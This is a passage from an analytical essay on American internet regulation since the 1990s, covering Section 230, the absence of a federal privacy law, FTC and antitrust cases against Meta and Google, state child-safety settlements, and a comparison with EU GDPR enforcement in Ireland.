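The paper also warns that too little government could do damage, for example if users exhausted a shared resource or if competition among internet providers failed. It mentions two regulatory decisions that helped the internet grow. The FCC had exempted internet providers from the access charges that long-distance carriers paid to local telephone companies, and many state regulators required the local companies to offer local calls at a flat monthly rate. While officials left internet companies alone, their regulation of telephone companies let Americans stay online for hours without paying by the minute.

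On 1 July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to the president, led the work, and Werbach edited the text. It sets out five principles:

1. The private sector should lead, through self-regulation where possible.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where government has to act, it should create a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment".
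4. Governments should recognise that the internet is unusual, and not assume that rules for telephones and television fit it.
5. The legal framework should be consistent across borders.

Clinton told the heads of all executive departments and agencies to follow these principles, in a memorandum printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, gave the approach its lasting name, "unregulation".

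The administration was trying to help a small industry. It expected online commerce to reach "tens of billions of dollars" by 2000, and thought that taxes, licences and rules written for one technology might prevent that growth. In the document, officials also treated the pacing problem as a reason for restraint, because they expected technology-specific rules to be out of date by the time they were final.

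But the restraint was conditional. The third principle still allowed government to ensure competition, protect privacy and prevent fraud. The administration preferred self-regulation on privacy but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if it did not work. It was firmer about data collected from children, warning that government might have to act if industry did not do so promptly.

### Children's data and copyright

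In 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. Other laws applied to the internet all along. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or claims under communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain claims about sex trafficking. The FTC could still pursue companies that deceived consumers.

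Section 230 also does not affect intellectual property law. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that hosts users' uploads avoids damages for their copyright infringement if it meets certain conditions, including removing infringing material promptly when the copyright owner complains.

That is close to the liability after notice that Wilkinson had called "an impossible burden" a year earlier. YouTube grew into one of the world's largest websites under that rule. Wilkinson's fears had some basis, because websites do delete lawful videos after mistaken or dishonest complaints, and a copied film is easier to recognise than a libel. Still, the copyright system is good evidence that large hosting businesses can survive a duty to respond to complaints. The different treatment of copyright and libel also fits Olson's theory of collective action, since film studios and record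 companies are few and well organised, while people in Zeran's position are not.

### Why no general privacy law followed

The time to reconsider privacy, as promised, came quickly. In May 2000 a majority of the FTC's commissioners asked Congress for a law on online privacy. In a random sample of websites that collected personal information, the agency had found that only one in five at least partly followed all four of its recommended practices. The next chairman, Timothy Muris, announced in 2001 that the FTC would concentrate on enforcing existing laws instead.

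By then Congress had passed separate laws covering health records, financial data and children, which protected some of the most sensitive information but left advertisers free to track adults. For years, later bills ran into the same two disputes. Companies wanted a federal law to preempt state laws, while states with stronger protections wanted to keep them. Consumer groups wanted individuals to be able to sue, which companies opposed. In July 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because California politicians objected that it would override their state's law.

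Lobbying is only part of the reason Congress did not pass a privacy law. Many supporters of a federal law preferred none at all to one that weakened existing state protections. Data collection was also legal by default, so companies that profited from it only had to keep Congress from agreeing.

### The case that light touch worked

Defenders of the policy think it made the United States the centre of the internet economy. R Street's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024) reports that the American digital economy produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, a tenth of GDP, and that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American. In *Commemorating 20 Years of Grade-A Internet Policy*, Hagemann (2017) contrasts the United States with Europe, where he thinks burdensome rules kept new companies from succeeding. He quotes Adam Thierer, a prominent advocate of "permissionless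 innovation", who believes that no technology has expanded human liberties faster than the internet and that things could easily have gone differently.

Magaziner defended the Framework at a conference in Aspen in 1999, after leaving the White House. According to R Street's account of the speech, he argued that a government that agrees not to act gives businesses a more predictable environment and brings the internet to more people sooner. He accepted that there would be "some negative side effects" and wanted to deal with them without losing the benefits. R Street concedes that some of his predictions were too hopeful, including that censorship would become "effectively impossible".

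*How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* (Rinehart, 2024) calls the policy "minimally viable regulation", after the software industry's habit of releasing a simple product and improving it in response to feedback. The government starts with a few essential rules and adds more as needed. This is an attractive way to handle uncertainty, but it works only if the government does add rules when problems appear. The FTC reported privacy problems in 2000, and Congress passed no general privacy law.

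The most convincing part of the defence is that new companies could start cheaply. In 1997 a newcomer could open an online shop or forum without a licence, and Section 230 meant that it did not need lawyers to check what its users wrote. Small services benefit most from immunity because they are least able to pay for a trial, even one they would win. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's decision to deny it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that Meta can afford to keep litigating, while smaller services may delete users' posts to avoid the expense.

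Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticizes courts for gradually weakening Section 230 over three or four years. Platforms still win important cases, however. Calvert's *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas* (2026) reports that a July 2026 ruling blocked a Texas law that would have made platforms monitor and filter content.

### Did the policy cause the growth?

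Much of the case for light-touch regulation rests on the assumption that it caused internet companies to prosper. The Cato Institute writes that countless websites have prospered "as a result" of Section 230. Rinehart says there is "a lot of good evidence" that platforms flourished because the government kept to its core tasks, but does not present it.

The think tank Copia's *Don't Shoot the Message Board* (2019) compares investment in internet platforms in the United States and in the European Union, where hosts had more limited protection. It estimates that Section 230 probably led to two to three times as much investment, and finds that platforms under the American system were five times as likely to raise more than $10 million.

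The comparison cannot separate the effect of Section 230 from other differences between the two places, such as the United States having more venture capital and a large market with one main language. An accompanying article, Techdirt's *Don't Shoot The Message Board* (2019), says that many factors affect investment and that the study is not definitive. It adds that Argentina strengthened its protections for hosts and saw little sign of a surge in investment.

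Changes within a country make a better test. Copia's *The Unintended Consequences of Internet Regulation* (2023), a report with ties to the technology industry, finds that American investment fell after Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018, and that investment in German social media companies fell relative to Britain and France after Germany required large websites to remove illegal content quickly. The German comparison is more useful because a worldwide change in investors' mood would have affected all three countries. But it covers only one country's law, and other events in Germany at the time could also have affected investment.

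The timing is also a reason not to give Section 230 too much credit. Werbach recalls that in 1997 the United States already had the vast majority of the world's internet users and virtually all the important online companies. The immunity was then a year old, and Wilkinson did not read it broadly until that November, in *Zeran*. That ruling can hardly explain American companies' early lead, though the general absence of special rules could.

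Some of that lead may have come from heavy regulation. In a chapter that Werbach summarises, the legal scholar Tim Wu argues that the government's antitrust case against IBM, which ran from the late 1960s to the early 1980s, opened up independent markets for software and personal computers. Most people remember the case as a waste of time because the government eventually dropped it. If Wu is right, Microsoft and Apple got their start partly because of an intervention that officials of the 1990s would have been reluctant to make.

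The United States never passed a general privacy law, so there is no before-and-after comparison for privacy. Weak rules made targeted advertising easier to sell, but nobody can observe how large Google and Facebook would have become under stricter ones. Immunity probably helped companies that host other people's posts, though nobody has measured well by how much. It explains much less about the success of Apple, which mainly sells its own devices but is often cited in the same argument.

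The success of the internet economy also does not show that a narrower legal immunity would have ruined it. Defenders of the light-touch approach tend to compare what happened with a heavily regulated internet, but many critics would have settled for limiting the immunity, for example by ending it when a company knew about a harmful post and did nothing.

### What companies were left to manage

Broad immunity helped produce "a mostly self-policing industry", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* (2019). Spier and Van Loo write in *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) that courts and legislatures "speculated" that market pressure would be enough to make platforms police bad actors. Market pressure works best when the people harmed are customers who can leave, and it does little for someone defamed by strangers on a website he does not use.

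Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) compares the large platforms to factories that leave the public to clean up their pollution. The harms it lists include lost privacy, misinformation, polarisation and effects on children. It does not measure these harms, and not all of them result from Section 230. The First Amendment would protect much misinformation even without Section 230. Companies could track their users because Congress passed no general privacy law, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls the resulting business "surveillance capitalism". Market concentration is mainly a matter for antitrust law, which applied to internet companies throughout.

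The optimists of 1997 were most clearly wrong about concentration of power. *Digital Tornado* argued that the internet was dynamic because neither monopolies nor governments dominated it. Looking back in 2020, Werbach wrote that the internet had produced extraordinary wealth, but that it had also created concentrations of power that by some measures exceed any before, and that people's view of it was now "darker, or at least more gray".

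### A competition law that large companies survived

Congress used the Telecommunications Act to try to prevent concentration in the telephone and cable industries. Digital technology let one network carry calls, television and data, so Congress allowed local telephone companies to sell television and long-distance service, and cable companies to sell telephone service. It expected them to compete in one another's markets.

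The obstacle to competition was what economists call an essential facility, something competitors need but cannot easily build themselves. A new telephone company is of little use to customers who cannot call people on the old one, and running its own wire to every house would be extremely expensive. The established company owned those wires, known as the "last mile", so it could keep a rival out by refusing to connect or by charging too much. Congress told the FCC to address these problems, and the agency carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions.

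Thirty years later, Brookings sums up the result as "scale won". Mergers reunited much of the old AT&T, which an antitrust suit had broken up, and a couple of national companies absorbed most local cable operators. The law partly succeeded, since rivals entered local telephone markets and cable companies began selling calls and broadband. But large companies could bundle services and use profits from one market to subsidise another, and these advantages outlasted the rules meant to offset them.

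The 1996 act's competition rules did not cover the new internet platforms. Google and Facebook started out on open networks where no established company could keep them from reaching users. Brookings argues that they later built closed systems that protected them from newcomers. It sees the same risk in AI, where a few companies control chips, cloud computing and leading models. It proposes that an expert agency guarantee competitors fair access to these resources before trying to govern the effects of AI. The act's history supports the concern about a few companies controlling resources that competitors need, but it also suggests that an access rule will not be enough if those companies can keep merging.

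## What did American enforcement against the platforms achieve?

The United States made few special rules for internet companies, so it had to rely on agencies, state attorneys general and courts to act after harm occurred. From 2011, the agencies and attorneys general pursued Google and Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) over privacy, competition and children's safety. They won more of the big cases than they lost, but the wins often came many years after the conduct began, and judges refused every request to break up a company.

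### From a consent order to a $5 billion fine

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users about privacy. Facebook had told people they could restrict posts to their friends, but apps those friends used could collect the posts too. In 2009 it had also made lists of friends public, including lists that users had hidden. Facebook accepted a consent order, which became final in August 2012. The order required it to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, get users' consent before overriding their settings, and get an outside assessment of those practices every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid nothing, because the FTC cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

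Google had accepted a similar order in 2011 over Buzz, a social network built into Gmail. Less than a year later, the FTC accused Google of breaking the order by tracking users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not. Google settled for $22.5 million, which was then the largest penalty for breaking an FTC order and equal to about four hours of the company's revenue.

The FTC's order against Facebook did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica affair. In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, collected data through a personality quiz app on Facebook. A few hundred thousand people installed it, and Facebook let it gather information about their friends too. According to Free Press' *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed to Stop Abuses*, data on up to 87 million users ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in 2015,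 yet its outside assessor, the accounting firm PwC, concluded in 2017 that its privacy controls were working. Most of the public heard about the affair from newspapers in March 2018.

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order (FTC, 2019). The agency alleged, among other things, that Facebook had promised in 2014 to stop giving apps data about users' friends but kept giving it to some developers for years. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also had to certify personally that the company was complying, and a false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties.

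Facebook's $5 billion fine was more than 200 times what Google had paid. But Facebook had taken in nearly $56 billion the year before (MPR News, 2019), so the fine amounted to about 33 days of revenue, or a little over a fifth of the year's profit. Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, MIT Technology Review reported. The rise doesn't show that investors thought the fine was trivial, because Facebook had already told them to expect $3 billion to $5 billion, and the settlement removed the risk of something worse.

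The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) blamed the violations on Facebook's business of selling advertising based on users' behaviour, which the settlement left intact. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, wanted to take Facebook to court and objected that the order did not restrict how the company collected or used people's data.

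The three commissioners in the majority replied in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) that the settlement "far exceeds" what they could expect after years of litigation. They were probably right about the money, given how small earlier penalties had been, but the dissenters had a better case on conduct. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the new order either, and proposed to bar it from making money from the data of users under 18.

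Meta disputes the FTC's power to change the terms of their settlement. In November 2026, seven years after the fine, Meta's lawyer argued that a federal court in Washington, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

In September 2026, the jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found that the company had willfully lied on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of the lies were about data privacy, and some were about how Facebook investigated other app developers after Cambridge Analytica.

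### What the FTC could not do

The FTC had so few people working on privacy that a company could reasonably expect to escape its notice. In 2019 its chairman told Congress that about 40 employees worked full-time on privacy and data security, for almost the whole American economy. Britain's privacy regulator had about 500 staff.

The FTC does better where Congress has passed a specific law. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle charges by the FTC and New York that YouTube had broken the 1998 children's privacy law. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it tricked people into Prime subscriptions and made them hard to cancel. Of that, $1 billion was a civil penalty, which the FTC could seek for a first offence because of a 2010 law on online subscriptions.

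In 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the FTC's main substitutes for fines. For decades the agency had gone straight to federal court to make companies give back money they had gained by breaking the law. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a judge had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion. All nine justices held that the law the FTC relied on lets courts stop a practice but does not let them order repayment. The FTC said it had used the power to seek repayment to return $11.2 billion to consumers in the previous five years.

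The agency can still seek refunds for deceptive practices, but it generally has to win an administrative case first and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Within three months of the ruling, the House passed a bill to restore the old power, but the Senate did not pass it.

### Google's search monopoly

The FTC had a chance to act against Google long before the government's present cases. It opened an inquiry in 2011, mainly into complaints that Google ranked its own shopping and travel services above those of competitors. In January 2013 all five commissioners voted to close that part of the inquiry, because they thought the changes to Google's results could plausibly have helped users. Google promised in a letter to stop copying rivals' reviews and to make it easier for advertisers to move their campaigns elsewhere. The inquiry's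 only consent order concerned patents.

Two years later, the FTC accidentally released part of an internal memo to *The Wall Street Journal*. The agency's lawyers had advised against suing over rankings but recommended suing over three other practices, including copying rivals' content and restricting advertisers. The agency's economists had been more sceptical.

The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over its contracts rather than how it ranked search results. Google was paying Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers, at a cost of more than $26 billion in 2021. Users can change the default, but most don't, so rival search engines get fewer users and less data to improve their results. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally used the contracts to maintain a monopoly.

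The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, and to ban Google's payments for default placement. In September 2025 he refused both requests. He prohibited exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and he later limited default contracts to one year. Mehta reasoned that a ban on payments could hurt the companies that depend on them, such as Mozilla, and that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines in a way nobody foresaw when the case began. He also followed a 2001 ruling in the Microsoft case, in which an appeals court told judges to be cautious about breaking up a company unless its illegal conduct clearly created its power.

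Both sides have appealed. The federal government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that without such a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to overturn the verdict itself. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in a filing covered by MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

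More than six years after the government sued Google, users have seen little change. The two sides asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports. They are also still arguing in Mehta's court about what his order requires. In October Google complained that the government was demanding more than the order required, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

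### Google's advertising business

When someone opens a web page, software called an ad server offers the page's advertising space for sale, and an exchange runs an auction for it in a fraction of a second. Google owns the leading ad server and the leading exchange. It got its ad server by buying DoubleClick, a deal the FTC cleared in 2007.

The Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. She also ruled that it had illegally tied the two products together, because websites had to use its ad server to get full access to its exchange. She rejected a third claim, about the tools advertisers use to buy space.

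The judge's decision on remedies became public in September 2026. She declined to make Google sell any of its advertising business, but the Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome "substantial relief". Google's exchange must now send live bids to competing ad servers, and both of its products must work with Prebid, an open-source system for running these auctions. Google must also share data and may not favour itself in bidding. The department credits its trial team with some of this relief, because Google kept offering new concessions during and after the remedies trial.

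Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that two judges have found Google guilty and left it with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. The objection has some force, because a company that keeps both products has a standing reason to favour itself, so someone has to keep checking that it obeys. A sale would remove the motive, but it takes years and can damage a product that works. Nobody can yet say whether Brinkema's order will be enough, because it is only a few months old.

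Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported in September that the Justice Department had not ruled out appealing the court's refusal to order a breakup.

### Instagram and WhatsApp

Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The FTC examined the Instagram purchase for four months and closed the matter without conditions. It did not challenge the WhatsApp purchase either, though it warned Facebook and WhatsApp to keep WhatsApp's privacy promises.

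In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that Facebook had bought companies that threatened it, and quoted a 2008 email in which Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". A judge dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because it included too little detail about Facebook's market share. The FTC filed a new version, and the case went to trial in April 2025.

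The FTC lost its case against Meta that November. It had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg found that Meta competes with both, since people now use Facebook and Instagram mostly to watch videos by strangers. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

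Judge Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, whatever power it may have had before. He did not rule that its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp had been harmless. The FTC may therefore have lost because it sued eight years after the Instagram deal and the case took another five. Supporters of light-touch regulation can point out that TikTok, a newcomer, took on Meta without any help from the government. Both could be true, and if Instagram had stayed independent, Meta might have faced a serious competitor years before TikTok arrived.

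The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 it urged the appeals court to reinstate its antitrust suit against Meta (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce and others have urged the court not to reinstate it (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*).

After the three cases, the federal agencies are "0-3" in their attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

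### Why Congress and the states struggled to protect children

In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal research in which Facebook staff had found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The next year a Democratic senator and a Republican senator introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). It would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent features such as endless feeds and notifications from contributing to harms like eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, as part of a larger package.

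The House did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended, and its sponsors had to start again in 2025. Technology trade groups had lobbied against it, although Microsoft and Snap supported it. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposed it, fearing that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid trouble, and Republican leaders in the House worried that officials would use the law against conservative speech. Still, the vote of 91 to 3 shows that Olson's scattered public can find support. Parents whose children had died campaigned for the bill, and they had a much stronger motive than the citizen who stands to gain $10.

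Congress can act when a harm is narrow enough. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent to their publication.

States passed broader laws, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged many of them under the First Amendment. The best-known case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), was about political speech. Florida and Texas had restricted platforms' freedom to remove posts, and the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts. A majority added that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. The majority left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to what each user clicks on.

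California ran into this problem with two laws meant to protect children. One required companies to assess and reduce the risk that their products would show children harmful material. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies judge and suppress lawful speech for the state. The other law restricted "addictive" feeds. In 2025 the same court let most of it stand for the time being but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

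### The child-safety suits

State attorneys general had more success with old laws against deception and unfair business practices. A large group of states sued Meta in October 2023, after a two-year investigation. They alleged that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked, lied about the danger, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. This approach avoided some of the legal obstacles posed by Section 230 and by the First Amendment, which does not protect a company that misleads its customers.

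The first verdicts came in other cases. In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico awarded the state $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children's mental health. A day later, in a private suit, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that in August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to take measures to protect young users and pay another $567 million. That money is for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

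The states' own trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta settled the following week, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The agreement covers every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. The judge approved it the day the states announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

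It goes further than anything that Congress or the FTC had managed to impose. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms:

- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- Meta may not send them notifications at night or during school hours, unless the default is changed.
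- Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
- Meta may not show them the number of likes on a post.
- An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns straight to the attorneys general.

The ban on like counts closely resembles the rule that the appeals court had blocked in California, but a company can agree in a settlement to terms that a legislature may have no power to impose.

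The states also addressed the risk that a strict time limit on Instagram would send teenagers to competing apps. If other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block grows to nine hours.

Meta's payment is smaller than the headlines suggest. Meta has to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion only if rivals adopt similar protections (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). The full $17.1 billion is over 12 times the next-largest privacy settlement by a big technology company in the past four years (Hong, 2026, *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*). But it is only about 31 days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, slightly less than the 33 days' worth that Facebook paid in 2019. If Meta pays the guaranteed $12.1 billion in ten equal yearly instalments,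 it is worth about $7.4 billion today at a 10% annual discount rate.

The changes to the apps may matter more than the money, if they work. Scientists disagree about how much social media harms teenagers on average. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it accepted that some young people are harmed. But the deception claims don't depend on the average effect, because Meta broke the law if it knew that some children were being hurt and told parents otherwise. The settlement came before the jury could reach a verdict on the states' claims.

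### Unwilling, powerless or beaten

| Case | Main dates | Result | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook privacy | Consent order 2012, settlement for breaking it 2019 | $5 billion and new oversight | Meta and the FTC dispute who oversees the settlement |
| Google search | Sued 2020, liability 2024, remedies 2025 | Data sharing and limits on contracts, no breakup | Both sides have appealed |
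| Google advertising | Sued 2023, liability 2025, remedies 2026 | Google must work with rivals' products, no breakup | The government had left an appeal open in September |
| Instagram and WhatsApp | Bought 2012 and 2014, sued 2020, FTC lost 2025 | None | The FTC has appealed |
| States' child-safety suit | Sued 2023, settled 2026 | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, and changes to the apps | The judge has approved the settlement |
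| New Mexico's child-safety suit | Sued 2023, verdict and order 2026 | $942 million and protective measures | The judge ruled on remedies in August |

These cases do not all support the charge of under-regulation. The best evidence for it comes from officials' decisions not to use powers they had, as when they closed the Google inquiry in 2013 and did not challenge the purchase of Instagram. Even these decisions were not obviously wrong at the time. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue, so the FTC would have had to persuade a judge that it would become a serious competitor. The Google decision looks worse, because the agency's own lawyers wanted to sue over some of the conduct. But Mehta's 2024 ruling was about default contracts, so it doesn't show that the commissioners were wrong about search rankings.

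These decisions also do not prove regulatory capture. Commissioners from both parties voted to close the Google inquiry, and honest doubt about winning would explain their votes just as well as industry influence. Later officials were much more willing to sue, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the companies control their regulators. The first Trump administration filed the search case and the suit against Facebook, the Biden administration continued both and added the advertising case, and the second Trump administration continued all three.

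Where the FTC lacked power, Congress is mostly to blame. It could have let the agency fine companies for a first deception, given it more staff, or reversed the effect of *AMG*. But Congress cannot override the First Amendment with an ordinary law. People who value platforms' freedom to choose what they publish will see the NetChoice rulings as a protection for the public, while those who think a feed is just a product will see a gap in the law.

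The FTC's defeat over Instagram and WhatsApp gives critics the least support. The agency failed to prove its case at trial, and a government that lost no cases would probably be bringing too few. The Google remedies are harder to classify, since the government proved that Google broke the law and the judges could have ordered a sale. They chose milder measures partly because they feared doing damage, the same reason officials gave in the 1990s for leaving the internet alone.

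## Did Europe's stricter rules work better?

The European Union had most of the rules that American critics wanted. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers almost every company that handles Europeans' personal data. Regulators can fine even a first offender up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In 2022 the EU added the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes platforms deal with illegal content and other risks.

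Europe's stricter rules did not work much better, which suggests that missing rules were not the main reason the United States struggled to control the platforms. Europe did force companies to change some products that American agencies left alone, but its most important privacy regulator has been about as slow as the American courts and has collected far less money.

### How privacy cases ended up in Ireland

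Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to one privacy regulator, the one in the country where it has its main European office. If a Spanish user complains to the Spanish regulator about Instagram, the case goes to this lead regulator, which investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned. They have four weeks to object. If the lead regulator rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute by vote. The lead regulator must then issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

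Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the biggest GDPR cases because Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main European offices there. Low taxes and an English-speaking workforce had attracted most of them before the GDPR existed. Corporation tax, much of it from American multinationals, made up more than a quarter of Ireland's tax revenue in 2023. If governments go easy on companies they are afraid of losing, we would expect the Irish regulator to be lenient.

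There is some evidence that it was. In a case about WhatsApp's privacy notices, the Irish regulator proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. The board made it reconsider, and the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million. In a case about Meta sending Europeans' data to the United States, the Irish regulator proposed no fine. The board insisted on one, and in 2023 the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine under the GDPR. The Irish regulator had thought a fine would be disproportionate because it was already ordering Meta to stop the transfers. Its proposals fit the theory, but they could also reflect an honest disagreement about the purpose of penalties.

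The delays are harder to defend. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, first complained about Meta's transfers in 2013, under an older law. The inquiry that led to the fine began in 2020 and took almost three years. A similar inquiry into TikTok's data transfers to China ran from 2021 to 2025 and ended in a €530 million fine. In September 2026 the Irish regulator fined Google €403 million for its handling of users' location data, in a case that goes back to complaints from 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026).

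France handled other 2018 complaints about Google much faster. Its regulator fined the company €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the first complaints, over the way it got users' consent to personalised advertising. France could act alone because Google had not yet given its Irish office real authority over the data. The Irish decision covered eight infringements and involved other countries' regulators, but the difference between eight months and eight years still suggests that the procedure caused much of the delay. In 2025 the EU agreed to limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases, starting in 2027.

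### Billions in fines, millions collected

The Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, or less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Under Irish law, a company doesn't owe a fine until a court confirms it, so a company that appeals keeps its money until the case is over. Google is contesting its €403 million fine, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). Tinder has gone to court over a much smaller fine of €11 million, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026).

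Delay also makes the fines cheaper. If Google loses and pays its €403 million fine in 2030, 12 years after the first complaints, the payment will be equivalent to about €128 million in 2018, at a 10% annual discount rate.

The companies expect to pay something. Meta's Irish arm has set aside €4 billion for data protection fines, according to The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026). Appeals have so far not overturned the biggest penalties. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the finding against TikTok and the €530 million fine.

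However, the same court told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending TikTok's data transfers to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). Meta was ordered to stop sending data to the United States, but it never had to because the EU and the American government reached a new agreement on transfers before the deadline. An order to stop would probably hurt a company that depends on moving data between continents more than the fine would, but so far neither company has had to carry one out.

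### Duties fixed in advance

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had a similar problem with competition law. In 2010 it began investigating whether Google favoured its own shopping service in search results. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. By then, many of the rival shopping sites that had complained were no longer serious competitors. The Commission also loses some of these cases. In 2024 a lower EU court annulled a €1.49 billion fine for Google's contracts with websites that carried its search advertisements.

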